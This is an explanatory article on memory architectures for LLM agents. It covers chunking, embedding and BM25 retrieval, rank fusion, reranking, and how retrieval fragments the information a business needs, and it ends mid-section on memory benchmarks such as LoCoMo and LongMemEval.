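# Memory architectures for LLM agents: structured external memory and the fragmentation of information

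## What is an LLM agent's memory, and how does it find a past interaction?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, calls tools such as a search engine or a customer database, and works over many steps or sessions. The agent's memory keeps a record of earlier work and adds the useful parts to the model's input. Since 2023, researchers and companies have designed many kinds of memory, from plain logs of old conversations to graphs of extracted facts. Whether the elaborate ones are worth the extra resources is still disputed.

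Suppose a company sells sterilizers to dental clinics and uses an agent to answer support messages. In March a clinic reports error E-47, and the agent traces it to a worn door seal and ships a new one. In June the clinic writes that the machine is doing the same thing again. The March conversation contains nearly everything the agent now needs, including the machine, the fault, the part, and what the agent promised. But the model can use that conversation only if the surrounding program finds it and places it in the model's input.

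### Why an agent needs a store outside the model

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means the programmer sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The programmer can even make up Claude's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them. A chat program seems to remember the previous sentence because the program sends it again. Anthropic now also has a beta feature, threads, that stores a conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, so it would be gone when a clinic writes again in June.

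Everything the program sends must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can read in one call. Developers measure the window in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model splits text into. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words for its current models. Besides the conversation, Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, every tool result, every image and the model's own output as taking up space in the window.

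Context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to about a million. *MemGPT* (Packer et al., 2023) lists sizes as of January 2024, including 2,000 tokens for the first Llama model and 8,000 for GPT-4 at its release. Assuming 1,000 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens per message, it estimates that these windows hold about 20 and 140 messages. Claude Fable 5.2 now takes a million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes 1,050,000, of which the input may fill 922,000. At 50 tokens per message, a million tokens hold 20,000 messages. That could cover one clinic's correspondence for decades, but a support desk with 1,000 messages a day would fill it in under three weeks, and sooner if the agent also reads log files and manuals.

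When the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface rejects the request with an error. Programs avoid this by dropping the oldest messages or by replacing them with a summary, which developers call compaction. Both methods lose information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of work from 2022 to early 2026, describes a hypothetical agent that handles 50 interactions a day and summarises its history as it goes. On the first day, someone instructs it never to call the production database directly. The instruction may survive the first summary, but rare details like this tend to be lost by the third, and the agent then calls the database.

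If the history does fit in the context window, accuracy still falls as the token count grows, and each call adds the cost of processing the whole history again. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) lists both among the reasons to build memories even when windows reach one or two million tokens. The usual remedy is external memory, a store outside the model that the program writes to during use and later searches for information to put in the context window.

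### External memory and knowledge in the weights

A model also holds knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Its general knowledge of dentistry, English or Python comes from these weights. This knowledge stops at a cutoff date, which OpenAI gives as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Later events are absent from that model's weights, and so is a private support conversation from any date, unless someone trained the model on it.

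A company could do that training, but the weights would make an awkward record. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers both kinds of storage, explains that a program can add, revise, merge or delete an item in an external store and log who did so. An item in the weights is hard to locate, and correcting it may take further editing or retraining. The survey rates weights and other internal model states weakest on auditing and deletion. If the clinic asks the company to erase its data, the company can delete the rows from an external store. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as an external repository, separate from the weights, that connects the frozen knowledge in them to a changing environment.

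Han and colleagues also distinguish memory from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the older technique of searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt. Both can use the same search method. But RAG started with fixed collections such as Wikipedia, whose contents somebody else had already chosen. A memory is built up from the agent's own work, so its designer must also decide what to store, when to change it and when to delete it.

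### Four kinds of memory

Researchers sort the contents of a memory with terms from psychology. The version that most of them use comes from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing agents:

- Working memory is whatever the context window holds at the moment.
- Episodic memory is a record of particular events, such as the clinic's messages of 12 March.
- Semantic memory is general knowledge without the occasion on which the agent acquired it, such as the fact that this clinic owns two sterilizers.
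- Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things, which sits partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code.

Du uses an agent that handles returns to show how the four work together. Each return request is an episodic record. After hundreds of them, the agent may infer a semantic rule, such as that customers whose goods arrive damaged qualify for express replacement within seven days. A stored script for processing a return is procedural memory, and working memory holds the open case. In Du's judgment, most existing systems manage only two of these layers well, and the step from many episodes to one rule is especially fragile.

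The terms are only labels, and Han and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that agent memory works like human memory. Other lists differ slightly. *Data Management for Agentic Memory* (Li, Tian and Zhou, 2026), a tutorial for database researchers, adds personal memory as a separate long-term kind. The distinction between episodic and semantic memory matters most in practice, because it is a choice between storing what people wrote and storing what a model concluded from it.

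### Writing, managing and reading

Zhang, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents*, split the work of a memory into three operations: writing, managing and reading. Du joins them into a loop with two equations. At step t the agent receives an input xₜ, perhaps a customer's message, and its memory at that point is Mₜ:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

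Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the upper equation, R retrieves the parts of memory relevant to the input, and π, the language model with its instructions, produces an action aₜ from the input, the retrieved text and the current goals gₜ. In the lower equation, U produces the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward signal rₜ. When the clinic writes in June, R should retrieve the March exchange, aₜ might be a reply that asks about the new seal, and U stores the June exchange with the March one.

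U stands for writing and managing together. It may only append new records, but in more ambitious designs it also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Engineers call the steps that turn interactions into stored memory the write path, and the steps that turn a question into retrieved memory the read path. The two depend on each other because the agent's actions add to the store that its later actions draw on. If the agent had wrongly recorded in March that the new seal cured the fault, its June answer would start from that error. Du points out that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

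Two systems from 2023, *Generative Agents* and MemGPT, set the pattern. In *Generative Agents*, a language model drives 25 characters in a small simulated town. Each character has a memory stream, a list of time-stamped observations in plain language, and a retrieval function selects which entries go into the prompt. Selection made the answers more specific in one example, where a café owner was asked what she was passionate about. Given a summary of all her experiences, she talked vaguely about events and cleanliness, but with selected memories she spoke of making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party. The model also periodically drew general conclusions from a character's recent observations and added them to the character's stream. MemGPT let the model itself move text between the context window and outside storage by calling functions, much as an operating system moves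 data between main memory and disk.

### Raw-history retrieval: cutting up the conversation

The simplest external memory keeps past interactions exactly as they happened and searches them. This is raw-history retrieval, which many papers call naive RAG. It uses no language model to store the history. Constructed memory instead has a language model first write something new from the history, such as a summary or a list of facts, and then searches that. The search steps are largely the same for both, so they are easiest to learn from the raw version.

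The program first cuts the history into chunks. Each chunk becomes a memory unit, the smallest item that a memory can return. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, lay out every conversation as continuous text with a timestamp on each message, then cut it into windows of 256 tokens, each repeating the last 32 tokens of the one before. A new window therefore starts every 224 tokens, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens yields 45 windows. Because of the overlap, a short sentence that straddles a cut still appears whole in one of the two windows.

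Chunks can also follow the structure of the conversation. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of chunk: every turn on its own, only the user's turns, and each user turn together with the reply. They tested these on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. With ten chunks per question and the stronger of two embedding models, separate turns gave 78.0% correct answers, user turns alone 72.0% and pairs 63.8%. With the weaker model, user turns alone did slightly better than the other two, and they were also best on average over the 64 combinations of search method and context size tested.

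Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that sizes from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference on MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions from 14 sources. The findings are probably compatible, because Bao and colleagues varied only the length, kept both speakers in, and had a later step that corrects some bad rankings.

Indexing only user turns can work well on average and still lose information a business needs. Such an index contains the clinic's complaint but omits the agent's message that a new seal was on its way. A company that needs to look up what it promised has to index both sides of the conversation.

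### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Next the program needs a way to compare a question with thousands of chunks. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings toward similar directions in that space. The program embeds each chunk once, when it stores the chunk, and embeds each question when it arrives. It then scores every chunk by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the chunk's vector d:

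cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, if vectors had only two numbers and a question were at (3, 4), a chunk at (6, 8) would score 50 / (5 × 10) = 1 because it points the same way, although its vector is twice as long. A chunk at (4, 3) would score 24 / 25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) would score 0. Ranking chunks by this score is called dense retrieval.

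Because the comparison is based on meaning, a question about a "steriliser that won't close properly" can retrieve a chunk about a worn door seal even if they share hardly any words. How well this works depends heavily on the embedding model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a small older model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and changed nothing else, accuracy on LongMemEval-S with single turns as units rose from 63.2% to 78.0%. On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 conversations, the same change made almost no difference (56.2% before, 56.0% after). A better embedding model is therefore worth trying first, but it may not help.

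Cosine similarity ignores time, and it cannot rank a minor remark below an important one on the same subject. *Generative Agents* therefore added two more signals, recency and importance. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory, reaching about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the memory. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. The program rescales all three signals to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Recency suits the characters in the paper's simulated village, but in a company it would push down a contract clause that nobody has looked up for a year, even if that clause is the one needed.

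### Keyword ranking with BM25

Embeddings are weakest where the exact string matters. Error codes, part numbers and surnames carry little meaning for an embedding model to work with, and a chunk about E-47 can land very close to one about E-74. Keyword search has the opposite profile. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(w) · f(w, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

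The sum runs over the words w of the question. The count f(w, d) is how often w occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length, and L is the average length of all chunks. The factor idf(w) is large for words that few chunks contain, so "E-47" counts for far more than "machine". The constants k₁ and b, usually set near 1.2 and 0.75, limit the effects of repetition and length. In a chunk of average length with k₁ = 1.2, one occurrence of a word multiplies its idf by 1 and three occurrences multiply it by 1.57. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs. The b term lowers the score of long chunks because they contain more words of every sort.

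BM25 finds nothing when the query and the stored text share no words, so many systems run it alongside embeddings, a combination called hybrid retrieval. Sheverev and colleagues tested this on 98 questions about 252 research papers on Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. These papers are full of model names and technical settings that embeddings do not distinguish well. Adding BM25 to embedding search improved results more than any other single change they tested. It brought three quite different memory systems into a tie for first place, within 0.03 points of one another on a ten-point scale. Customer conversations differ from research papers, but support tickets, invoices and contracts also contain many identifiers, so keyword search probably helps there too.

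The wording of the stored text also affects search. *Reproducing LightMem* (2026), a re-run of experiments on one constructed memory, points out that a model that writes memories changes the words and size of the indexed text, so the same search method may behave differently. For example, if a customer typed "E-47" and the summary says "sterilizer fault", the summary no longer contains the one word BM25 could have matched.

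### Merging two rankings

Hybrid retrieval leaves the program with two ranked lists whose scores it cannot simply add. A cosine never exceeds 1, while a BM25 score has no fixed ceiling and depends on the collection. Reciprocal rank fusion gets around this by discarding the scores and keeping only the positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, defined the fused score of a document d over a set of rankings as

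RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d))

where r(d) is the position of d in each ranking and k is a constant, which they fixed at 60. (This k has nothing to do with the k in "top-k".)

Suppose the clinic's June problem leads the program to search for the E-47 repair. Two chunks from March compete:

| Chunk | Position by BM25 | Position by embedding | Fused score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The clinic asks what E-47 means | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.03202 |
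| The agent confirms a new door seal for the E-47 fault | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 |

The confirmation ranks first overall, although neither search ranked it first, because the constant k is large. With k = 0, the clinic's question would come first, scoring 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 against 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the confirmation. The order flips once k exceeds 2. A large constant reduces the advantage of first place, so agreement between the lists counts for more than a high position in one of them. Cormack and colleagues wanted this effect, to keep one search engine with unusual rankings from dominating the result.

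Fusion is less sensitive to the constant than the continued use of 60 suggests. In a pilot test, Cormack and colleagues fused 30 configurations of a search engine and measured mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the list. The score was 0.2072 with a constant of 0, 0.2145 with 60 and 0.2098 with 500. All three beat the best single configuration, which scored 0.2016. Agents usually fuse two lists instead of thirty, so the size of the gain may differ. Zhou and colleagues used the same method to combine BM25 with each of three embedding models, and these combinations were three of the eight search methods in their study.

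### Reranking, and how many chunks to return

Embedding a question and a chunk separately is fast, because the chunk's vector is computed before the question arrives. It is also crude, because the embedding model condenses the chunk without access to the question. A cross-encoder is a model that reads the question and one chunk together and outputs a single relevance score, so it can detect that a chunk mentions the right machine but the wrong fault. These scores can't be computed in advance, so the program applies the cross-encoder only to a shortlist, a step called reranking. In the pipeline of Bao and colleagues, which has no keyword step, cosine similarity picks the 128 closest chunks and a cross-encoder then chooses the best 15.

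Reranking moves the work from storage to search. On a sample of 10 conversation histories and 110 questions, their system took 50 seconds to store everything and 256 seconds to search, or about 2.3 seconds per question. With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, removing the cross-encoder lowered the score on MemoryAgentBench from 48.32 to 44.40. Most of the loss was in questions that require finding a particular passage, where the score fell from 67.85 to 59.13.

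The program then places the highest-scoring chunks in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. Returning the k best memory units is top-k retrieval, and k is the setting people argue about. Bao and colleagues tried a range of values:

| Chunks returned | Change in score against k = 15 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −11.73 |
| 5, 10, 30 or 60 | within 1.3 points |
| 120 | −14.57 |

A single chunk is plainly too few. Performance also drops at 120 chunks, even though 120 chunks of 256 tokens come to about 31,000 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-4o mini's context window. The extra text itself hurt performance, mainly on questions about long stretches of text and questions where an old statement conflicts with a newer one. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model may well tolerate more text. Performance changes little across a wide middle range of k, which makes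 it easier to choose k without a test set.

The value of k is also a poor measure of how much text the model receives, since ten user turns may come to 300 tokens and ten full exchanges to 5,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested token budgets as well as fixed counts. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, for example, the program adds units in order of rank until the next one would exceed the limit. Some constructed memories that looked competitive at equal k lost much of that advantage at equal token counts.

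Chunks come back in order of relevance, so a chunk from June may well appear above one from March. The model can tell which statement is later only from the timestamps that Bao and colleagues leave in the text.

The steps so far assume a usable query, but customers do not phrase their messages as search queries. The clinic's June message, that the machine is doing the same thing again, contains neither "E-47" nor "seal". BM25 has nothing distinctive to match, and an embedding of the sentence lies closest to other vague complaints. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the useful record is a crash log from two sessions earlier. A language model can rewrite the message as a query, using the customer's name and product from the current session. The program can also send several differently worded queries and fuse the results, or search with the agent's current subgoal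 as well as the customer's words. Each remedy adds a model call or a longer search to the read path, and the quality of a rewritten query depends on what the context window already contains about the customer.

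## How does retrieval of past interactions fragment the information a business needs?

Even a well-worded query returns a ranked list of separate pieces. One piece is enough if it holds the whole answer, like the March message about the clinic's door seal. But many business questions need several pieces, which were often decided on different days. Fragmentation occurs when information needed together is stored in separate memory units, so a search returns only some of it. This can happen even when the store contains every message.

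### A contract renewal in six conversations

In an invented example, the sterilizer company renews its service contract with Northgate Dental, a group of clinics, and the two sides settle the terms over three months.

| Conversation | What it settled |
| --- | --- |
| 12 January | Price: $48,000 a year |
| 26 January | Contact: Dana Ruiz now signs for the clinics |
| 9 February | Discount: 10% for payment in advance |
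| 2 March | Delivery: two replacement machines by 15 May |
| 16 March | Exception: free weekend repairs at the Elm Street clinic |
| 6 April | Approval: the finance director accepts the discount |

A salesperson then asks the agent to draft the renewal. If each memory unit holds one of these items and k is 3, the search can return at most half of them, however good its ranking. The model will probably still write a fluent draft. A missing price would stand out, but nobody reading the draft could tell that it lacks the weekend exception. Northgate would find out from its first bill for a Saturday repair. (The example is also a kind one, because all six conversations are in the agent's own history. In many companies the approval would sit in an email or a finance system instead.)

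A larger k removes the ceiling, but the search still has to find each item. Suppose it finds each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then finds 4.8 of the six on average, but finds all six with probability 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. To have a 90% chance of retrieving the complete contract, it would need to find each item with probability of about 0.983. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to any workflow that depends on n facts. If each fact is correct with probability p, all of them are correct with probability of roughly pⁿ. The arithmetic is correct, though the researchers have an interest in the conclusion because they work at xmemory, whose product stores memories as records with fixed fields.

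Independence is a simplifying assumption. It helps that passages with similar wording tend to be retrieved together, but they also compete for the same k places.

Many retrieval tests cannot detect when a set of search results is incomplete. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) points out that most of them count a search as successful once one relevant document appears in the results. Its own comparison of keyword and vector search did the same on HotpotQA, whose questions need at least two documents. Results can therefore all be relevant and score well, yet lack a fact that the answer requires. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) finds this gap especially in questions about several sessions.

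### Chunk boundaries follow time

A program splits a history into chunks in message order, so one chunk may hold the end of a conversation about a door seal and the start of one about the renewal, while the rest of the renewal conversation comes weeks later. *MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) calls this temporal-structural misalignment, meaning that closeness in time is an unreliable guide to whether two passages belong to the same topic or event.

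The researchers checked both directions on two benchmarks, LongMemEval-S and LoCoMo. LoCoMo is a set of questions about ten long conversations, each between two people. To see whether neighbours share a topic, they cut the histories into two-message segments and compared the embeddings of adjacent segments. GPT-4o then judged samples of 100 pairs. Where similarity dropped sharply, it found a change of topic in 23% of LoCoMo pairs and 47% of LongMemEval-S pairs, compared with 3% and 12% where similarity stayed high.

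To see how far apart related messages lie, they measured the spread of the evidence for each question q:

spread(q) = (position of last needed message − position of first) / (number of messages − 1)

Of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, 409 require evidence from two or more messages. For 186 of these, the distance between the first and last needed messages is at least 30% of the conversation's length. In this group, the distance averages 353 messages and 58% of the conversation's length, so a chunk long enough to hold all the evidence would typically contain more than half of the conversation.

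Histories differ a great deal in how often similar segments that lie far apart belong to the same thread. Luo, Xu and Yang had GPT-4o judge pairs of such segments, and it placed 70% of the pairs in LoCoMo in the same thread, but only 5% of those in LongMemEval-S. An account in which one contract runs for months probably resembles LoCoMo more closely, though neither benchmark contains business correspondence.

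Retrieval can make a model much worse at answering questions that combine several facts. These questions are harder even when the model reads the whole history. In Luo, Xu and Yang's tests on LoCoMo, DeepSeek-v4-pro with the full history correctly answered 85.5% of single-fact questions and 76.0% of those that combine facts. With plain retrieval, it answered 80.5% and 50.3%, so the gap between the two types widened from 9.5 points to 30.2.

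Plain retrieval gave a very different result on the same benchmark in *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026), where GPT-4o mini scored 85.9% on single-fact questions and 82.6% on questions that combine facts. The two teams set up their searches differently, and the harm from fragmentation evidently depends a lot on the set-up. It may also depend on how old the evidence is. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested plain embedding search on LoCoMo, scoring answers by word overlap with the reference answer. The score fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the earliest evidence needed lay further back. Questions that need older evidence probably also need more pieces of it, so the drop may mix two effects.

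### Near-duplicates fill the k places

Customers and agents repeat themselves. After the January call, four later messages might repeat Northgate's price, each with the clinic's name, the word "renewal" and a sum of money. The passage from the call and the four messages all match a question about the renewal terms, and with k = 5 they could fill all five search results.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* that repetition makes a conversation history harder to search than the document collections RAG was first used on. Wikipedia articles cover different subjects, so ten good matches usually contain ten different pieces of information. In a conversation history, the same events and phrases recur, and the detail that matters may be one small difference among many similar passages.

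The paper introducing xMemory, a hierarchical memory (unrelated to the company xmemory), measured waste in retrieval on LoCoMo by counting how many retrieved blocks it took to cover every content word of the reference answer. Plain retrieval needed 10.81 blocks on average, about twice as many as xMemory. Matching words is a rough stand-in for finding evidence, since a block can contain the right word in an unrelated sentence.

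Feng and Fan give the example of a LoCoMo question about which of Deborah's family and friends have passed away. A complete answer includes her father, her mother and her friend Karlie. The standard search returned repeated records about her father and one about the mother of someone named Anna, but missed Karlie.

The reason is that top-k retrieval scores each unit alone. It picks the set S of k units with the largest total

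Σ g(q, m), summed over the units m in S,

where g(q, m) is the score of unit m against the question q. Another record of the father's death adds as much to this total as the first one did, although it tells the model nothing new. Records that merely share people, topics or events with the needed one can also outrank it, which is the problem that *NEAR* (2026) sets out to correct.

### Old and new versions look alike

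Near-duplicates are particularly awkward when one updates the other. Suppose the company first offered Northgate a 15% discount and later changed it to 10%. The sentences recording the two offers differ by one number, and a question about the discount matches both.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. In a set of labelled pairs, facts that contradicted an earlier fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to it, and facts that repeated it had 0.800. With 22 and 32 pairs, that difference means little, and Yadav also sells a remedy. The overlap is still plausible, because changing a number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. A similarity threshold therefore cannot separate updates from repetitions.

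*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is a larger test, using 468 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held every version, and each question asked for the current one. Cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. For 97%, the top five results included both an old and a current version, so the model usually received the right answer along with a wrong one.

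Showing dates resolves most of these conflicts. When Murshed printed the year beside each statement, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, rose from 55.8% to 95.9%. Reordering the statements without showing dates was less reliable. Putting the newer of the two best matches first lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy to 32.9% but raised GLM-4.6's from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Dates cannot help if the search does not return the newer version. *SAGE* (2026) analyzed the errors of a graph-based memory and found that 36 of 39 wrong answers about updated facts occurred because the needed memory, though stored and reachable, was outside the top ten results. One question concerned a man whose health had gone from "Excellent" to "Poor". The search returned an older record of his improvement from "Good" to "Excellent".

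### One customer under several names

Dadhich, who works at the memory company Maximem, uses the term identity fragmentation when a store keeps one person or organisation under several unlinked names. Dadhich's example is a customer who appears as "Sarah", "Sarah Chen" and "SC". A search returns only the part of her history stored under the name closest to the query. Northgate might likewise appear as "NDG", "Dana's clinics" or "the Elm Street people".

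Murshed tested a mild form of this. The first statement about each subject used the full name, as did the questions, but later statements used a short form, such as a surname or an initial and surname. The share of questions for which cosine similarity ranked a current version first fell from 46.4% to 11.1%, and for BM25 it fell from 40.0% to 6.2%. Only the oldest statement matched the name in the question, so the search was more likely to rank it above the current version.

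Murshed then matched the names in statements and questions against a list of known subjects, and ranked each subject's newest statement first. That brought the figure to 83.1%. In *FIRME* (2026), a memory for investor records, storing and reusing alternative names added 7.8 to 12.1 points on one measure of how usable the memory was.

Most companies already have a list of customers with account numbers, so inconsistent naming is probably the easiest cause of fragmentation to address. Ordinary conversation is messier than these tests, though, because Murshed shortened names mechanically, and a message such as "she's fine with it" contains no name to match.

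### Six kinds of question

Fragmentation matters more for some questions than for others. Petrov and colleagues list six kinds of question that people ask of a memory. The examples here come from the invented sterilizer company.

| Kind | Example | What a correct answer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme | What have we been discussing with Northgate? | A few representative passages |
| Single fact | What delivery date did we promise? | The passage with the date |
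| Aggregation | How many customers got a discount this quarter? | Every discount, counted once |
| Current state | Who signs for Northgate now? | The latest change |
| Relation | Which customers with a discount also get free weekend repairs? | Two facts per customer, joined |
| Absence | Which renewals still lack an approval? | A check of every renewal |

Similarity search suits the first kind because the passages are largely interchangeable. If it misses one of eight conversations about the renewal, the summary will still be about right. Petrov and colleagues regard similarity as only a heuristic for the other five, because it finds text about a subject, and text about delivery may not contain the delivery date.

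Retrieval works well for single facts. In Feng and Fan's comparison on LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o mini with plain retrieval correctly answered 87.1% of questions about what the user had said in one session and 94.6% of those about what the assistant had said. But it correctly answered only 53.9% of questions about updated facts, 45.9% of those that required combining sessions, and 41.4% of those that required reasoning about time.

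Counting or listing records requires finding all of them, which a top-k search does not guarantee. Suppose 40 customers got a discount this quarter. With k = 10, an agent that counts its results will get at most 10. With k = 100, it could find all 40, but if the search finds each one with probability 0.95, independently, it will find them all only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A ranked list also doesn't show where the discounts end and similar passages begin, so the model has to decide which passages describe actual discounts and notice when two describe the same one.

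Proving absence is harder still, because when nobody has approved a renewal, there is no message about the missing approval to retrieve. Top-k search still returns the k closest matches, which are probably approvals of other renewals. To find the unapproved renewals, the agent needs complete lists of renewals and approvals, and must check one against the other. If it misses a single approval, it will falsely report that a customer's renewal is still waiting. Petrov and colleagues add that a value may be absent because the two sides never mentioned it, left it open, or rejected an option outright.

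### Larger k, better ranking and repeated search

The easiest remedy is to return more units, which works up to a point. On LoCoMo, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found that A-MEM, a memory made of linked notes, retrieved the needed evidence for 69.5% of questions with five results and 85.9% with ten. They call retrieval an "evidence-completion problem", in which gathering the whole set of evidence matters more than ranking one good item first.

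The value of k is usually fixed in advance, but the number of pieces needed varies by question. A renewal needs six and the quarterly count needs 40. Setting k high enough for every question brings back the loss of accuracy that Bao and colleagues measured at 120 chunks. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with whole texts in the prompt. Accuracy was 42.6% on short texts and 19.0% on medium ones, whereas SimpleMem, a memory that compresses and filters, stayed at about 35% on both.

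Better ranking is a second remedy. An ordinary cross-encoder does little about duplicates because it reads one unit at a time, and all five passages that quote Northgate's price deserve a high score. Feng and Fan's method, MemPursuit, instead chooses each unit for what it adds to those already chosen. It takes the best match first, then finds the weighted average of the chosen units' vectors that is closest to the question's vector q and subtracts it from q. The remainder r points toward the part of the question that the chosen units do not yet cover, so the next pick is the unit whose vector has the largest dot product with r.

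A made-up example with two-number vectors shows the difference. The question is (0.8, 0.6), two passages about the price are (1, 0) and (0.99, −0.14), and a passage about the discount is (0, 1).

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Product with r after the first pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 0.80 | already chosen |
| Price again | 0.71 | −0.28 |
| Discount | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Top-k retrieval with k = 2 would return the price twice. After MemPursuit picks the first price passage, the residual r is (0.8, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.6), so the discount passage scores much higher than the other price passage.

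With ten units per question, this raised the share of LoCoMo questions for which the search found every needed session from 77.1% to 84.5%, and it raised accuracy by 7.2 points. The search still missed at least one needed session for about one question in six. The method can only choose among candidates from the initial search, and the question's vector has to be at least loosely related to the missing information. The request "Draft the Northgate renewal" is related to price but has little connection to weekend repairs in Elm Street.

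Finally, an agent can read what it has found, work out what is missing and search again. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested this targeted follow-up on LoCoMo with two Claude models. It improved evidence coverage and answer accuracy but required extra computation for each question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* splits the question into a list of requirements and selects memories that together cover the list. For the renewal, the list might be price, contact, discount, delivery and approval. If each item gets its own search, the items no longer compete for the same places in the search results, which should help a great deal.

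The exception is difficult to retrieve reliably because a model that knows contracts may well think to search for exceptions, but it cannot know how many there are. If the search comes back empty, the agent cannot tell whether Northgate has no exception or the search missed it. Petrov and colleagues accept that hybrid search and reranking improve coverage, but object that neither can guarantee completeness. They are right, though a query over fixed fields guarantees completeness only for the facts that a person or model has entered in those fields.

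## How is agent memory tested, and what do the scores mean?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from two tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. In both, a memory system processes a long history and then answers questions about it, and a program or a second language model grades the answers. A score therefore depends on the memory, the history, the model that writes the answers and the grader. Current papers also use several other tests, three of which add something these two lack.

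| Test | History | Questions or tasks | Usual scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations of about 16,600 tokens | 1,986 questions, often cut to 1,540 | Word overlap or an LLM judge |
| LongMemEval-S | About 115,000 tokens, different for each question | 500 questions | LLM judge |
| BEAM | 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 questions | LLM judge with a list of criteria |
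| MemoryAgentBench | Long texts, about 193,000 tokens on average | 2,071 questions | Varies with the question type |
| MemoryArena | Whatever the agent does in earlier sessions | 701 tasks with 6.9 linked subtasks on average | Share of tasks or subtasks solved |

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S

Maharana, Lee and colleagues made LoCoMo by having pairs of LLM agents chat over as many as 32 sessions (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024). Each agent had a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators edited the conversations for consistency. The commonly used version has ten conversations, which average 27.2 sessions each according to *AMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system.

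*LoCoMo*, in the documentation for the model-testing toolkit EvalScope, includes a sample question: "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" The correct answer is 7 May 2023. The evidence is a single message in a session dated 8 May, so the model has to work out the day from the session's date. A model whose memory kept the message but not its date could not answer.

Of the 1,540 questions in common use, 841 need one fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time and 96 also need general knowledge. Another 446 are adversarial, meaning they are designed to elicit an answer that the conversation does not support. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves them out because they fall outside the usual comparison, and most papers do the same. The omission matters for business use because these questions test whether an agent will admit that it has no record of something, such as a discount nobody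 offered.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, built LongMemEval-S from 164 attributes of an imaginary user, such as possessions and life events. Human experts wrote questions about these attributes, and a language model then wrote conversations in which the user reveals each needed fact in passing. For example, a user might reveal that they just bought a car while asking for help with car insurance. A program mixes these conversations with unrelated ones, about 50 in total, and most questions need evidence from several conversations.

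Zhou and colleagues count 127 questions about time among the 500, 121 that combine information from several sessions, 72 about a fact that changed and 150 that draw on a single session. The remaining 30 rest on a false premise, and the right response is to decline to answer. Because that group is so small, one answer changes its score by 3.3 points.

### Longer histories, and tasks instead of questions

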